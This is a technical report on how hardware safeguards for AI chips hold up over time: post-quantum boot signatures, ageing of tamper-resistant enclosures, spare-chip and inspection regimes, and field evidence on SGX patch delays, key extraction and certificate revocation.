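Post-quantum signatures are much larger than the ones they replace. The table gives sizes in bytes for P-384 and three replacements. ML-DSA-87 is the strongest version of NIST's main post-quantum signature. Its security relies on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. LMS and SLH-DSA are hash-based, so their security relies only on a fingerprint function such as SHA-2.

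| Algorithm | Signature | Public key | Limit on signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | 96 | 96 | None in practice |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 2,592 | None in practice |
| LMS (192-bit fingerprints, tree of height 15) | 1,620 | 48 | 32,768 |
| SLH-DSA (smallest version) | 7,856 | 32 | None in practice |

Vought's technical appendix gives the size of ML-DSA signatures as about one to two kilobytes, but even the smallest version produces 2,420-byte signatures. An engineer who relied on the appendix's estimate could reserve too little memory.

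The extra size of post-quantum signatures and keys matters most during start-up, when a chip has little working memory. It adds little to network traffic. An attestation with Nvidia's chain of five certificates contains six signatures and five public keys, which take up about 1 kilobyte with P-384 and 41 kilobytes with ML-DSA-87. When a site restarts 10,000 GPUs, the ML-DSA-87 signatures and keys total about 400 megabytes.

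LMS suits a boot program because it has small signatures and a tiny public key. But an LMS key is a bundle of one-time keys, each of which may sign only one message. If the signer uses one twice, an attacker may be able to forge a signature, so the signer must keep a record, called the state, of which keys it has used. Ordinary maintenance can make this record outdated. A company that restores its signing server from last month's backup also restores last month's record, and will then reuse every key it has used since.

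The NSA advises signing and keeping records inside protected hardware, and says backup procedures must prevent reuse of one-time keys. It requires signers that are themselves national security systems to use validated hardware, without exceptions. Commercial firms that sign firmware may not be subject to this rule, so a chip maker's record-keeping could depend on its own discipline. Keeping copies of a key in different places, the usual protection against losing it, also becomes riskier because two copies could sign with the same one-time key.

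Whether LMS is practical depends on how many signatures the signer needs. A vendor that releases 50 firmware versions a year would take about 650 years to use up an LMS key with 32,768 signatures. The authoriser in Petrie's off-switch design, which would issue about 23,000 licences a second, would use it up in less than two seconds. The largest LMS tree that NIST allows has about 33.5 million signatures, which would last that authoriser 24 minutes. If a million chips each needed a firmware licence every quarter, the same tree would last eight years. The NSA suggests ML-DSA where a signer needs more signatures than one key from LMS or the similar scheme XMSS can reasonably provide, or where several signing systems share the work, and both conditions apply to an off-switch authoriser.

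### What roots of trust support

Post-quantum secure boot already exists in published designs. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia for chip makers to build into processors and accelerators. Its first version checks firmware with ECDSA P-384 and can also require an LMS signature. Version 2.0, announced in October 2024, adds a circuit for ML-DSA-87 and checks an ECDSA signature together with either an LMS or an ML-DSA one. Fuses in the chip can mark individual keys as revoked, so a vendor that loses control of one key can switch to the next.

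OpenTitan, another open-source root of trust, comes as a separate security chip. Google reported in February 2025 that Nuvoton, a Taiwanese chip maker, had begun producing it with a secure boot option based on SLH-DSA. SLH-DSA is a cautious choice because it needs no record of used keys and does not depend on lattices. But the NSA does not approve it for any use in national security systems, so the option would not meet the 2027 purchasing rule. The NSA wants to keep its list of approved algorithms short because adding more generally makes it harder for products to work together.

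Less public information is available about the AI chips themselves. Nvidia's role in Caliptra does not show which of its GPUs contain it, which version they use, or whether Nvidia has turned on the post-quantum check. A published design may take years to reach customers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that work starting in January 2027 might not reach all leading designs until the end of 2030.

A buyer should therefore ask separately about the algorithm that checks the first firmware, the algorithm behind the chip's attestation key, and the algorithms in the certificates above that key. A vendor can replace the certificates from its own offices. Vought tells agencies they must move device attestation to post-quantum algorithms to prevent device spoofing, but a chip with a fixed elliptic-curve attestation key may be unable to comply.

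### A chip made in 2026

Suppose a manufacturer makes an AI chip at the end of 2026 with ECDSA P-384 as the only algorithm in its boot program, and the owner expects to use the chip until the end of 2032. The official timetable affects each kind of owner differently.

- A defence agency that buys the chip for a national security system in December 2026 just avoids the rule for new purchases. It must still phase the chip out by the end of 2030, two years early, and so loses a third of its working life.
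- A civilian agency that uses the chip in a high-impact system must have post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031 and loses one year. Vought tells agencies to identify systems that cannot support the new algorithms and to give their replacement priority.
- A private cloud provider can run the chip until the end of 2032 without breaking any of these rules, unless a federal contract says otherwise. NIST will have deprecated the algorithm two years earlier, so the provider accepts the risk itself.

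The chip whose secure boot a regulator relied on would therefore still be in ordinary commercial use after the government had removed it from its most sensitive systems. By Mosca's inequality, the chip is safe only if nobody can break P-384 before the chip is scrapped at the end of 2032.

If someone could break the boot key in 2031, it would be a more attractive target than any attestation key. Each chip has its own attestation key, so an attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip, but vendors often use one boot key for a whole product line. Anyone who recovered that key could sign firmware for all those chips, including firmware without a licence check. The chips would start normally and give false assurance.

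The vendor could do little for a chip already in service. It could add a post-quantum check to later firmware, but the boot program would still accept a forged first stage that left out the check. Rollback protection would not help, because a forger could give the firmware a higher version number. An external root of trust on the server board could check a second, post-quantum signature before the chip starts. This would help an honest owner against remote attackers, but an owner who wanted to evade the controls could remove the external root of trust.

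The regulator could stop accepting attestations from such chips on a set date. If it announced that date by the time the chips were sold, their owners could plan for the shorter life. The problem would continue after 2032 if the manufacturer kept selling the same design, since a chip sold at the end of 2028 would be in service until the end of 2034.

### Does cryptographic agility solve this?

Official advice relies heavily on cryptographic agility. Vought wants agencies to make all their systems agile by the end of the decade, for example by selecting algorithms in configuration files instead of fixing them in the program. The NSA advises buying equipment with spare memory and processing power so software updates can add future algorithms. In MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, Yaroslav Rosomakho, chief scientist at the security company Zscaler, measures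 readiness by how quickly an organisation can respond when the recommended algorithms change.

Anthropic's November 2026 work on theoretical attacks strengthened the case for agility because ML-DSA was one of the two algorithms it concerned. The attack is impractical at real key sizes, but ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic as saying that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which ML-DSA relies on. A manufacturer that makes ML-DSA the only algorithm in a boot program is assuming that nobody will improve on such attacks while the chip is in use.

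Agility helps with everything above the boot program, because verifiers, certificate authorities and licence services can change algorithms by updating software. An existing check must approve each update, but the boot program performs the first check, so nothing earlier can approve a change to it. The NSA similarly says that even an agile system may need a quantum-resistant root of trust years before the rest of it migrates. An agile chip is one whose designers put several algorithms into read-only memory, and it can switch only among those.

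Supporting several algorithms also allows downgrade attacks, in which an attacker gets a device to use an old algorithm that it still accepts. Once someone can forge ECDSA signatures, a chip that accepts either ECDSA or ML-DSA is no safer than one that accepts only ECDSA. Vought therefore recommends ensuring that owners can restrict devices to acceptable algorithms. The NSA says systems should first prefer the new algorithms and later accept nothing else. For an AI safeguard, the second step must also be irreversible, because the owner may be the one who wants to return to the old algorithms. The vendor could use a fuse for this, since no firmware can restore ECDSA once the chip has blown it.

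The vendor still has to decide when to blow the fuse. If it does so too early, a chip whose spare or emergency firmware has only the old signature will not start, and so fails closed. If it never does so, perhaps because the product is old and its engineers have moved on, the chip fails open even though it contains everything it needs to be safe. Agility makes migration possible, but the vendor still has to carry it out on every chip, and an isolated data centre might not receive the instruction at all.

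Requiring both signatures every time avoids the decision. Caliptra's second version takes this approach, which cryptographers call a hybrid. A forger must break both algorithms, and there is no weaker option to fall back on. However, the NSA is confident enough in its chosen algorithms not to require hybrids for security, and it warns that they add complexity and lead to a second migration when users eventually drop the old algorithm. It also notes that more security products fail from implementation or configuration errors than from weak algorithms.

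These objections are weaker for a boot program, because only one vendor signs for it and nobody will migrate it again. Pairing ML-DSA with LMS would protect even better against quantum computers, because a weakness in lattice cryptography would leave LMS's hash-based signature intact. But the vendor would have to protect two private keys for the life of the chip and keep a record of which LMS one-time keys it had used. If it lost either private key and had no spare in the fuses, it could never patch the chip again.

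Petrie and Aarne suggest retrofitted designs that replace a component operators can already swap, such as the network card or the server's management controller, with one that checks the accelerator's work. If the new component's algorithm failed, the operator could replace that component and keep the expensive accelerator. However, a part that is easy to replace may also be easier to separate from the accelerator, so the designers would have to protect it with a secure enclosure.

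## Laboratory tests: how tamper-resistant enclosures age

Secure enclosures have parts that wear out or drift. Some need a battery, and others rely on an electrical or radio measurement that must stay almost constant for years. Researchers have tested a few designs under heat, damp and changing workloads, but *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) finds only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

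### Four kinds of enclosure

A seal is the simplest protection. It is a tag, coating or resin that nobody can open and restore without leaving marks. An inspector later compares it with a record of its original condition. A seal needs no power, but it does nothing between inspections. As it ages, the inspector may find it harder to tell wear from tampering.

A battery-powered mesh reacts to tampering without an inspector. The manufacturer wraps the circuit board in a flexible sheet printed with fine conducting tracks. A monitoring circuit measures the tracks continuously and erases the device's keys if a track breaks, but its battery eventually runs out. IBM built its 4765 cryptographic coprocessor this way, as a card that stores and uses keys inside a server.

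An enclosure can also work as a physical unclonable function (PUF). *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al., 2019) describes a cover with a mesh whose electrical capacitance varies slightly from one cover to the next. At start-up, the device measures these variations and uses them to compute the key that decrypts its data. Damage to the cover changes the measurements, so the device can no longer compute the key. The cover needs no battery, but its capacitance drifts with temperature and age.

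*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with two antennas inside a metal case. One sends a signal, and the other receives it after it has bounced around inside the case. A monitor compares the received signal with a reference recorded when the case was known to be intact. Temperature, humidity, vibration and moving fans shift the signal. The system also needs a battery, because the monitor cannot confirm that the case stayed intact while the power was off. Its main advantage for maintenance is that the owner can open the case, close it and record a new reference, which is impossible with a mesh.

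Petrie and Aarne consider all four for flexHEG. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if the parties only want to verify how someone used a chip, because inspectors can look for opened devices. To enforce a promise about future use, the enclosure must disable the chip before anyone can remove the controls. Petrie and Aarne's options for doing this include capacitors that overload the chip's circuits, antifuses spread through the chip and, more experimentally, a reactive material that burns it. With any of these, a false alarm destroys an expensive chip.

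A PUF could disable the accelerator more gently, by withholding the key that decrypts its firmware. But one leaked copy of the unencrypted firmware might re-enable every chip disabled this way.

### Batteries

The monitoring circuit in a mesh enclosure runs from the day the factory closes the enclosure until the end of the product's life, including in transit. According to Immler and colleagues, manufacturers typically send these modules by priority shipping in insulated boxes with gel packs, because heat, cold or vibration could set off a false alarm. IBM specified an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C for the 4765. Hewlett-Packard's Atalla module, a similar product, used ten batteries, two on its carrier board and eight on an expansion card.

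When the 4765's battery is empty, the card loses its keys and there is no longer any guarantee that it is intact. The monitoring circuit can't distinguish a dead battery from one that an intruder disconnected, so it treats both as tampering. A technician must therefore connect the new battery before removing the old one.

A card can draw on the server's power while the server is running, but it depends on its battery when the server is off. A spare on a shelf depends on its battery all the time, so sealed spares kept for emergencies may have erased their keys by the time an operator needs them.

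Suppose a data-centre company has 100,000 sealed devices and replaces each battery every five years, an interval chosen only for illustration. Its technicians replace 20,000 batteries a year, or about 55 a day. If they make a mistake once in 1,000 replacements, 20 devices a year lose their keys.

A larger battery would not remove the problem. Obermaier and Immler (2018), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, argue that battery power conflicts with sensitive measurement, because the circuit must draw very little current for the battery to last for years. They recommend more work on PUF enclosures. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also suggests exploring PUFs as a way to avoid batteries.

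### Tests of a battery-free cover

The cover that Immler and colleagues tested is a flexible printed circuit about 14 cm square. The device takes 128 readings from it and assigns each to one of about 40 intervals. Error correction then repairs a limited number of wrong readings, so that the device computes the same key every time.

The team measured 115 covers to see how much they varied, but used only three covers and one measuring circuit for the temperature test. Between −20 and 60 °C, typically no more than three to five readings went wrong, few enough to leave a clear gap between drift and damage. In a group of 16 readings, the largest drift after correction was less than 130 points on the team's scale, compared with an interval about 500 points wide.

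*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) analysed the same measurements and reported much larger drift. Most readings stayed within 700 points of their value at 20 °C, but the largest change was 1,500 points, at 60 °C. The difference may come from how each team corrected the raw readings. A reading gives a wrong value once it moves about 250 points from the middle of its interval. If the larger figures are right, a hot device could therefore fail to compute its key, and so fail closed, without any tampering.

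Stronger error correction could remedy this, but it would also undo some of the changes that an intruder causes. A cover that tolerates seasonal changes might then also tolerate a small intrusion. Garb and colleagues designed a code to distinguish the two and estimated from a simulation that it would give 100 bits of security from a 306-bit secret.

To test ageing, Immler and colleagues also put covers through several cycles of drying at 110 °C, exposure to 90 °C and 85% humidity, and drying again. Most readings then returned to within 30 points of their original values. The exceptions were in the folded flaps, which the team had left unsecured so that it could remove the covers for measurement. The measuring circuit did not go through these cycles, so the test gives little evidence of how the electronics would age.

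Engineers often use the Arrhenius equation to convert time in a hot chamber into time in service. It gives the factor by which heat speeds up ageing as

exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)],

where T₁ is the service temperature and T₂ the test temperature, both in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E measures how strongly heat affects the particular ageing process. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a part ages about 16 times as fast at 90 °C as at 50 °C, and a test equivalent to six years takes about 138 days. If E is 0.5, the factor is only 7 and the test takes about 300 days. Immler and colleagues give neither the length of their test nor a value for E, so a buyer cannot convert their result into a lifetime.

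An owner can always deal with ageing by enrolling the device again, which means measuring the cover afresh and deriving a new key. Some drift may also settle by itself. In one prototype, which uses a camera to photograph a layer of glitter, the errors stopped increasing after about 23 temperature cycles. A manufacturer could put such an enclosure through those cycles before recording its reference measurement.

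### Ageing in memory-based keys

Many chips derive a key from their static random-access memory (SRAM) instead of from an enclosure. Each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and small manufacturing differences make most cells usually start at the same value each time. Holding that value for a long time weakens the transistor that pulls the cell towards it, so the cell becomes more likely to start at the opposite value.

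Most tests speed up ageing with high temperature and voltage. Rui Wang and colleagues instead ran 16 Arduino boards, which are small hobbyist computers, under normal conditions for two years and published the results in 2020. Over about 175 million measurements, the number of bits that differed from the original reference rose by 19.3%, from roughly 2.5% of all bits to 3%. If errors kept growing at that rate for six years, they would reach about 4% of bits, and designers commonly allow for more than twice that error rate. A chip can slow this increase by storing the opposite values after it reads the key.

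Memory ageing therefore looks manageable, although memory in a hot accelerator may age differently from memory in an Arduino. The larger limitation is that an SRAM key does not show whether someone opened the case, so a device that uses one in place of a stored key still needs a tamper-resistant enclosure.

### Tests of radio sensing

Staat and colleagues tested their system for ten days in a working, fan-cooled server. They alternated the processors between idle and full load in cycles of about three hours, which changed the processor temperature by more than 20 °C. Before the test, they took 300 measurements in normal operation and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most. A robot then simulated intrusions at 117 positions in the part of the case that the antennas covered well.

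The system detected intrusions at 114 to 116 of the positions with a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 with radio chips that cost less than $5 each. The team set the threshold high enough to exclude all the normal variation in its own data, so these results count as having no false alarms. The test therefore shows how many intrusions the system would miss at that threshold, but not how often a normal server would set off an alarm in the following month. Even a fresh ten-day run with no false alarms would have shown only that the true rate was below about 110 a year, at 95% confidence.

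The original system also uses a very wide band of radio frequencies, which regulators may not allow. In *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment at 250 positions in a desktop computer. With the threshold again set for no false alarms, the system missed nothing when it used a band 7 gigahertz wide, but missed 77.2% when it used a single 20-megahertz band.

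The case also held a panel that changes how radio waves reflect inside it. The team had kept the panel at one setting. When they tried others, the system missed between 36% and 70% in the same narrow band. The panel helps, but somebody has to find good settings for each machine, and might have to find them again after a repair that moves a cable.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show ageing. Staat and colleagues suggest that the monitor could update its reference to follow slow changes, but warn that researchers would first have to study how an intruder might exploit this. A monitor that accepts any sufficiently slow change could give false assurance.

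### How far the tests are from an AI rack

An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne, so 72 of them can produce about 86 kilowatts. Some racks need liquid piped directly to the chips to remove this much heat. The enclosure can fit between the chip and the cooling plate, where it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it goes elsewhere, either the pipes must pass through it or the liquid must circulate inside it and transfer heat out at its boundary.

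Pipes and pumps would introduce drift that tests with fans do not cover, such as changes in flow or air bubbles in the coolant. Steady liquid cooling might help, though, by keeping the temperature more constant. The fast data links between chips must cross the boundary too, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists both cooling and these links as unsolved problems for tamper-proofing.

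The radio tests used one server and one desktop computer, and the cover tests used parts without the resin that would hold them in a finished product. A more informative test would run several sealed, liquid-cooled racks through a year of training jobs, power cuts and transport, and count the false alarms.

### What a certificate covers

Buyers who can't run such tests often rely on certificates. FIPS 140, the US government's standard for modules that store and use keys, has four levels. Staat and colleagues note that from level 3 upwards, a module should detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. Hewlett-Packard's Atalla module had certificates at levels 3 and 4. According to Immler and colleagues, the only apparent difference was that the level 4 version also erased its keys outside a set temperature range. A higher level can therefore make a device more likely to fail closed when the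 air conditioning breaks down. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with level 4 certificates, sold by IBM and Private Machines.

FIPS 140-3 has replaced FIPS 140-2, and NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list. Federal agencies should not choose modules on that list for new systems, but may keep using those they already have if they judge the risk acceptable.

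The change of status leaves the buyer without a current assessment of the module, but it does not affect the battery, mesh or sensors, so the module is no easier to open. A vendor that never sought a FIPS 140-3 certificate may also be preparing to end support for the product.

A valid certificate doesn't show that an old unit still works, because laboratories test samples of a design, not the devices in service. The certificate also covers only particular firmware versions. An owner who installs an urgent patch may have to run uncertified firmware until a laboratory evaluates it, so certification can discourage upkeep.

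### Sealed racks and failing chips

Designers would prefer to keep enclosures sealed permanently, but AI chips fail often enough to make this difficult. In 2024, Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Faulty GPUs interrupted the training 148 times and faults in their memory interrupted it 72 times, for a total of 220 interruptions, or about 1.3 per 100 GPUs. At that rate, there would be 9.1 interruptions per 100 GPUs over a full year, or about 6.5 in a sealed rack of 72.

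Not all of these needed a repair. Meta said that staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days and that automation handled the rest. The number of repairs lies somewhere between three and the total, since software can move a job to another machine and leave the broken one for a technician.

Later in 2024, Apostolos Kokolis and colleagues at Meta published failure rates for two research clusters with older A100 GPUs. They found 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days in one cluster and 2.3 in the other. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about 21 and 8 failures a year per 72 GPUs. These figures are higher partly because they include network faults and failures of other server parts, but a sealed rack would contain many of those parts too. The rates differ nearly threefold between two clusters at the same company, so any single estimate is very uncertain. Neither source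 covers liquid-cooled Blackwell racks.

### Spare chips

Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare accelerators in the enclosure so that it can keep working after a few have failed. Suppose a rack of 72 GPUs must keep at least 64 working for six years without being opened. The table uses Meta's Llama 3 failure rate and assumes that failures are independent and equally likely every year.

| Share of interruptions that disable a GPU for good | GPUs lost in six years | Chance that eight spares are enough |
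|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 4 | 99% |
| 25% | 9 | 42% |
| 50% | 17 | 0.5% |

Eight spares are ample if one in ten interruptions is permanent, but probably too few if one in four is. An operator could check its own repair records to see which rate is closer before ordering sealed racks. It would also need to allow for failures with a shared cause, such as a coolant leak that disables several GPUs at once.

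Spares are expensive, since eight for every 64 working GPUs add 12.5% to the number of chips. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners would regard an extra cost of 1% to 2% as significant in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if there were high-level support. The owner could recover some of the cost by using the spares for less important work until it needed them.

Over-provisioning is simpler in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where central switches connect the chips, than in the grids Google uses for its own AI chips, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours. Spare GPUs don't help when a switch, pump or power supply fails, unless the enclosure contains spares of those too.

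### Supervised opening

The alternative is to open the enclosure with an inspector present. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has used seals and cameras for decades. Its traditional metal seals are single-use. An inspector later replaces each seal and sends the old one to a laboratory, which compares the marks inside with a record made before use. The agency's electronic seals monitor a loop of optical fibre and record each opening, but they need fresh batteries. The IAEA has also replaced generations of seals and cameras as their parts became obsolete.

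If seals are replaced on schedule, none has to last as long as the facility it protects. Petrie and Aarne think similar seals and cameras would be fairly simple to adapt for AI, since data centres already have cameras. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals were apparently not secure, but they expect inspectors to notice large-scale tampering.

Inspectors would need to visit AI racks far more often than a store of nuclear material, which can stay closed for months or years. A site with 100,000 GPUs in racks of 72 would have about 9,000 interruptions a year at Meta's rate. If one in ten required opening a rack, inspectors would have to attend two or three repairs a day, so they would probably need a permanent office at the site.

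1. The inspector checks the seal and the enclosure's records before anyone opens it, because opening it destroys the evidence of earlier tampering.
2. The technician replaces the faulty part while the inspector watches.
3. The inspector checks the identity and firmware of the new part, using attestation if the part supports it.
4. The technician closes the enclosure, and the inspector fits a new seal or records a new reference measurement.
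5. The responsible authority certifies any new keys.

Recording the new reference is the most delicate step. If someone has altered the rack and the inspector misses it, the system will treat the altered state as normal and give false assurance from then on. The same risk applies when an owner re-enrols an ageing PUF, so owners should not be able to do this alone.

Smaller enclosures would reduce the need for inspectors. If the manufacturer sealed each tray of four GPUs instead of the whole rack, a technician could swap the tray without opening it and send the faulty one to a secure workshop. The tray's three working GPUs would be out of use until the workshop repaired it, and the links between trays would need encryption because they would run outside the enclosures. An enclosure around a single chip would never need opening, since the owner could replace the chip. But Petrie and Aarne expect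 larger enclosures to be quicker to design, because they don't have to fit each accelerator so closely. The first sealed systems may therefore need the most supervised repairs.

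## Measurements in the field: how quickly fixes and revocations arrive

Laboratory tests show how parts age, but safeguards also need fixes for flaws discovered after the device is sold. The best field evidence on how fast such fixes arrive concerns Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a trusted execution environment that Intel has dropped from its consumer chips but still offers on servers. *SoK: SGX.Fail*, a 2022 survey by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, measured how long computer makers took to release fixes and examined two services that depended on those fixes.

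### How Intel restores trust after a flaw

When someone finds a flaw that breaks SGX, four things have to happen before attestation is reliable again.

1. Intel writes new microcode, the low-level instructions that control how the processor carries out commands.
2. The computer maker adds the microcode to an update of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and tests it on each model.
3. The owner installs the update and restarts the machine.
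4. Intel changes its attestation service, so that machines without the fix get the status "out of date" instead of "trusted".

SGX is designed to withstand a hostile operating system, so the fix had to come through the BIOS. Computer makers test these updates carefully because a faulty one can ruin the motherboard. Intel has since made it possible on some newer servers to apply the fix and update the attested version from the operating system.

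Until Intel changes its status, a machine with a publicly known flaw still attests as trusted. Intel delays the change to give makers and owners time to update. Genkin and Garman, who co-wrote the study, point out in their 2023 talk *SGX.Fail* that some services want the change at once while others need months, but a single Intel service had to set one date for both.

### How long the fixes took

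The team downloaded every BIOS update it could find from six makers and searched them for Intel's fixes to six serious flaws. About 5,300 of the roughly 173,000 microcode updates were the first to fix one of the flaws on a particular model. The table gives median delays in days.

| Delay measured | Fastest maker | Slowest maker | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From disclosure of a serious SGX flaw to a BIOS with the fix | 25 (HP) | 125 (Lenovo) | 52 |
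| From the first BIOS with any new Intel microcode to the maker's own | 37 (HP and MSI) | 329 (Lenovo) | 61 |
| The same for AMD microcode | just over 70 (MSI) | 1,043 (Lenovo) | 98 |

Genkin and Garman's slides put the delay after a major flaw at 37 to 329 days. In the paper, those figures cover all Intel microcode, whether or not it fixes a security flaw, so 25 to 125 days is the better estimate for urgent fixes. Van Schaik and colleagues suspect that their method overstates Lenovo's AMD figure.

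Even the urgent fixes were slow compared with fixes for ordinary software. The paper cites a study in which 78.8% of software flaws had a fix by the day they were disclosed.

The real delays were longer than the table suggests. The team counted only models that eventually received a fix, and it could not check remotely which BIOS version a machine was running. It suspects that many owners never installed the updates, because installation is manual and most people avoid it.

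### Secret Network and PowerDVD

Secret Network is a blockchain that keeps its users' transactions private. Every computer in the network, or node, holds the same master key inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of memory. In 2022, anyone could add a node for less than a dollar if the machine passed Intel's attestation.

That August, researchers disclosed a flaw that could expose an enclave's secrets. The dates come from the paper *How Stuff Gets eXposed* and its website, SGX.Fail.

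| Date | What happened | Days since disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Researchers told Intel privately | −247 |
| 9 August 2022 | The flaw became public | 0 |
| 1 October 2022 | The SGX.Fail team warned Secret Network | 53 |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stopped accepting new nodes | 56 |
| 2 November 2022 | It readmitted processor types without the flaw | 85 |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel changed the status of some unpatched machines | 112 |
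| January 2023 | Intel's date for other popular servers and desktops | about 150 |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original deadline | 210 |

For eight weeks, a vulnerable machine could join the network and receive the master key while Intel's service still reported it as trusted. The SGX.Fail team obtained the key this way, then deleted its copy. It found no way to tell whether anyone else had obtained the key. Secret Network's developers estimated that 4% of the nodes registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, but SGX.Fail notes that a careful intruder could have avoided being counted.

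A new master key would protect later transactions but not those already on the blockchain. The damage was this broad because every node held the same key, so one unpatched machine was enough to expose it. A company that released one model-decryption key to 10,000 attested GPUs would be taking a similar risk.

PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on personal computers, used SGX to protect the keys that decrypt them. Its maker, CyberLink, knew the attestation status of each machine and accepted outdated ones anyway. The researchers used a flaw public since 2018 to obtain an attestation key from an unpatched computer. CyberLink's server then gave them disc keys because it could not distinguish their software from a genuine enclave. They expected CyberLink to go on accepting outdated machines because it could not ask ordinary film viewers to keep updating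 their BIOS.

### Reject unpatched machines or accept them

A service must either reject unpatched machines and lose users, or accept them and lose the guarantee the hardware was meant to provide. Van Schaik and colleagues call this the developer's dilemma. At the median manufacturer, half the models still had no fix 52 days after disclosure. A service that rejected unpatched machines would have turned away the owners of those models for all that time, even if they installed every update promptly.

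Secret Network's freeze was a compromise that let existing nodes keep running but blocked new ones from joining. SGX.Fail suggests that a service could impose such a freeze automatically whenever someone publishes a serious flaw. An AI company could similarly let current jobs finish but withhold new secrets from affected chips. This would limit the number of exposed machines, but it wouldn't protect the secrets already on them.

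A regulator has no customers to lose, but it would face much the same choice. If it rejected every chip with a known flaw from the day the flaw was disclosed, owners would be breaking the rules before they could get a fix. It seems fairer to start the owner's deadline when the fix comes out and to set the vendor a separate deadline for producing it. Until both deadlines had passed, the regulator would have to rely on other evidence, such as inspections.

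### Weak keys and ignored revocations

Surveys of the wider internet cover devices on which nobody enforces updates. *Widespread Weak Keys in Network Devices*, a 2012 study, found that routers, firewalls and server management cards had generated guessable keys because they lacked a good source of randomness when first switched on. The researchers notified 54 manufacturers.

A follow-up, *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (2016), used internet scans from July 2010 to May 2016. The researchers could break more than 313,000 of 81 million distinct keys. Many manufacturers seemed never to have produced a patch, and owners of affected devices rarely installed the patches that did exist. The number of vulnerable devices rose in the years after disclosure, and even a public security advisory from the manufacturer made little difference.

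More recent figures are better. The security-ratings company Bitsight sampled 10 million keys from each year and found that the number of weak keys fell from over 20,000 (about 0.2%) in 2015 to just over 1,200 (about 0.012%) in 2021. Some of that fall may come from growth in the number of healthy keys rather than from repairs. Most of the devices that still had weak keys were of kinds reported in earlier studies, so manufacturers appear to have fixed their new products while old ones stayed in service.

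A factory can make the same mistake on a larger scale. *Detecting Weak Keys in Manufacturing Certificates* (2023) examined about 226 million device certificates that one vendor had issued over 12 years, and found weak keys in millions of devices. Nvidia also installs its GPUs' attestation keys at the factory, so a similar fault there would leave chips with weak keys even if they had passed every check since they were made. There is no evidence of such a fault, but the vendor in the 2023 study had shipped products for years before anyone tested their keys for this weakness.

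Revoking a bad key helps only if software checks for the revocation. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Yabing Liu and colleagues, 2015) tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system. Browsers often skipped the check, and mobile browsers never made it. The revocation list built into Google Chrome contained only 0.35% of all revocations. Browsers have changed since, but the reasons for skipping the check still apply to any check that relies on a remote service. Fetching the answer takes time, and a browser that required one would block good websites whenever the revocation server was down.

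Secure Boot revocations have also arrived late. Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows start-up software in January 2022 but did not revoke the old signed copies. In March 2023, the security company ESET reported malware that used one of those copies to get past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 computers. Microsoft released a revocation that May but left it switched off by default, because it would stop older recovery disks from starting. A computer with every patch installed could therefore still accept the flawed version.

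Large numbers of revocations can also slow a system down. In SGX's original attestation scheme, each attestation takes longer as more keys in the machine's group are revoked. Van Schaik and colleagues estimate that each revoked key adds 5 milliseconds, so 720,000 of them in one group would make a single attestation take about an hour. Nvidia's revocation service reports the status of one certificate at a time, so it shouldn't have this problem.

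### Keys taken from up-to-date machines

In 2025, researchers obtained attestation keys from machines whose status was fully up to date. The researchers had physical access to the machines, just as the owner of an AI chip has physical access to the chip.

The vendors treated these attacks as outside their responsibility. Intel said its memory encryption was not meant to withstand them and that it did not plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier that administrators use to track a flaw. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that position in October, when the researchers extended their work to newer Xeon processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix. Nvidia also treats physical attacks as out of scope, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*.

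The owner therefore has nothing to install. A review by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, explains that microcode cannot repair the weakness, which lasts for the life of the hardware. When firmware can address a flaw, a vendor may release a fix even if the flaw is officially out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one such flaw, which also requires physical access and for which AMD released fixes dated 2 December 2025.

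Intel did not mention revoking any keys in either of its notices. Revoking the keys the researchers extracted would be easy but achieve little, because the owner of any similar machine could extract another without disclosing it. Revoking every key of that processor type would stop the forgeries but also shut out all honest owners.

The services that relied on these processors made most of the changes. Secret Network again stopped admitting new nodes, limited the network to a list of known operators and changed its master key. It also planned to let operators vote on newcomers and to detect hardware that is no longer supported. Phala, a company that runs programs in TEEs, announced on 30 September that it was moving beyond SGX. Four weeks later, the researchers published the same kind of result for Intel's newer technology, so switching to another TEE may not have helped much. Oasis, another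 blockchain, said its layered design had left it unaffected.

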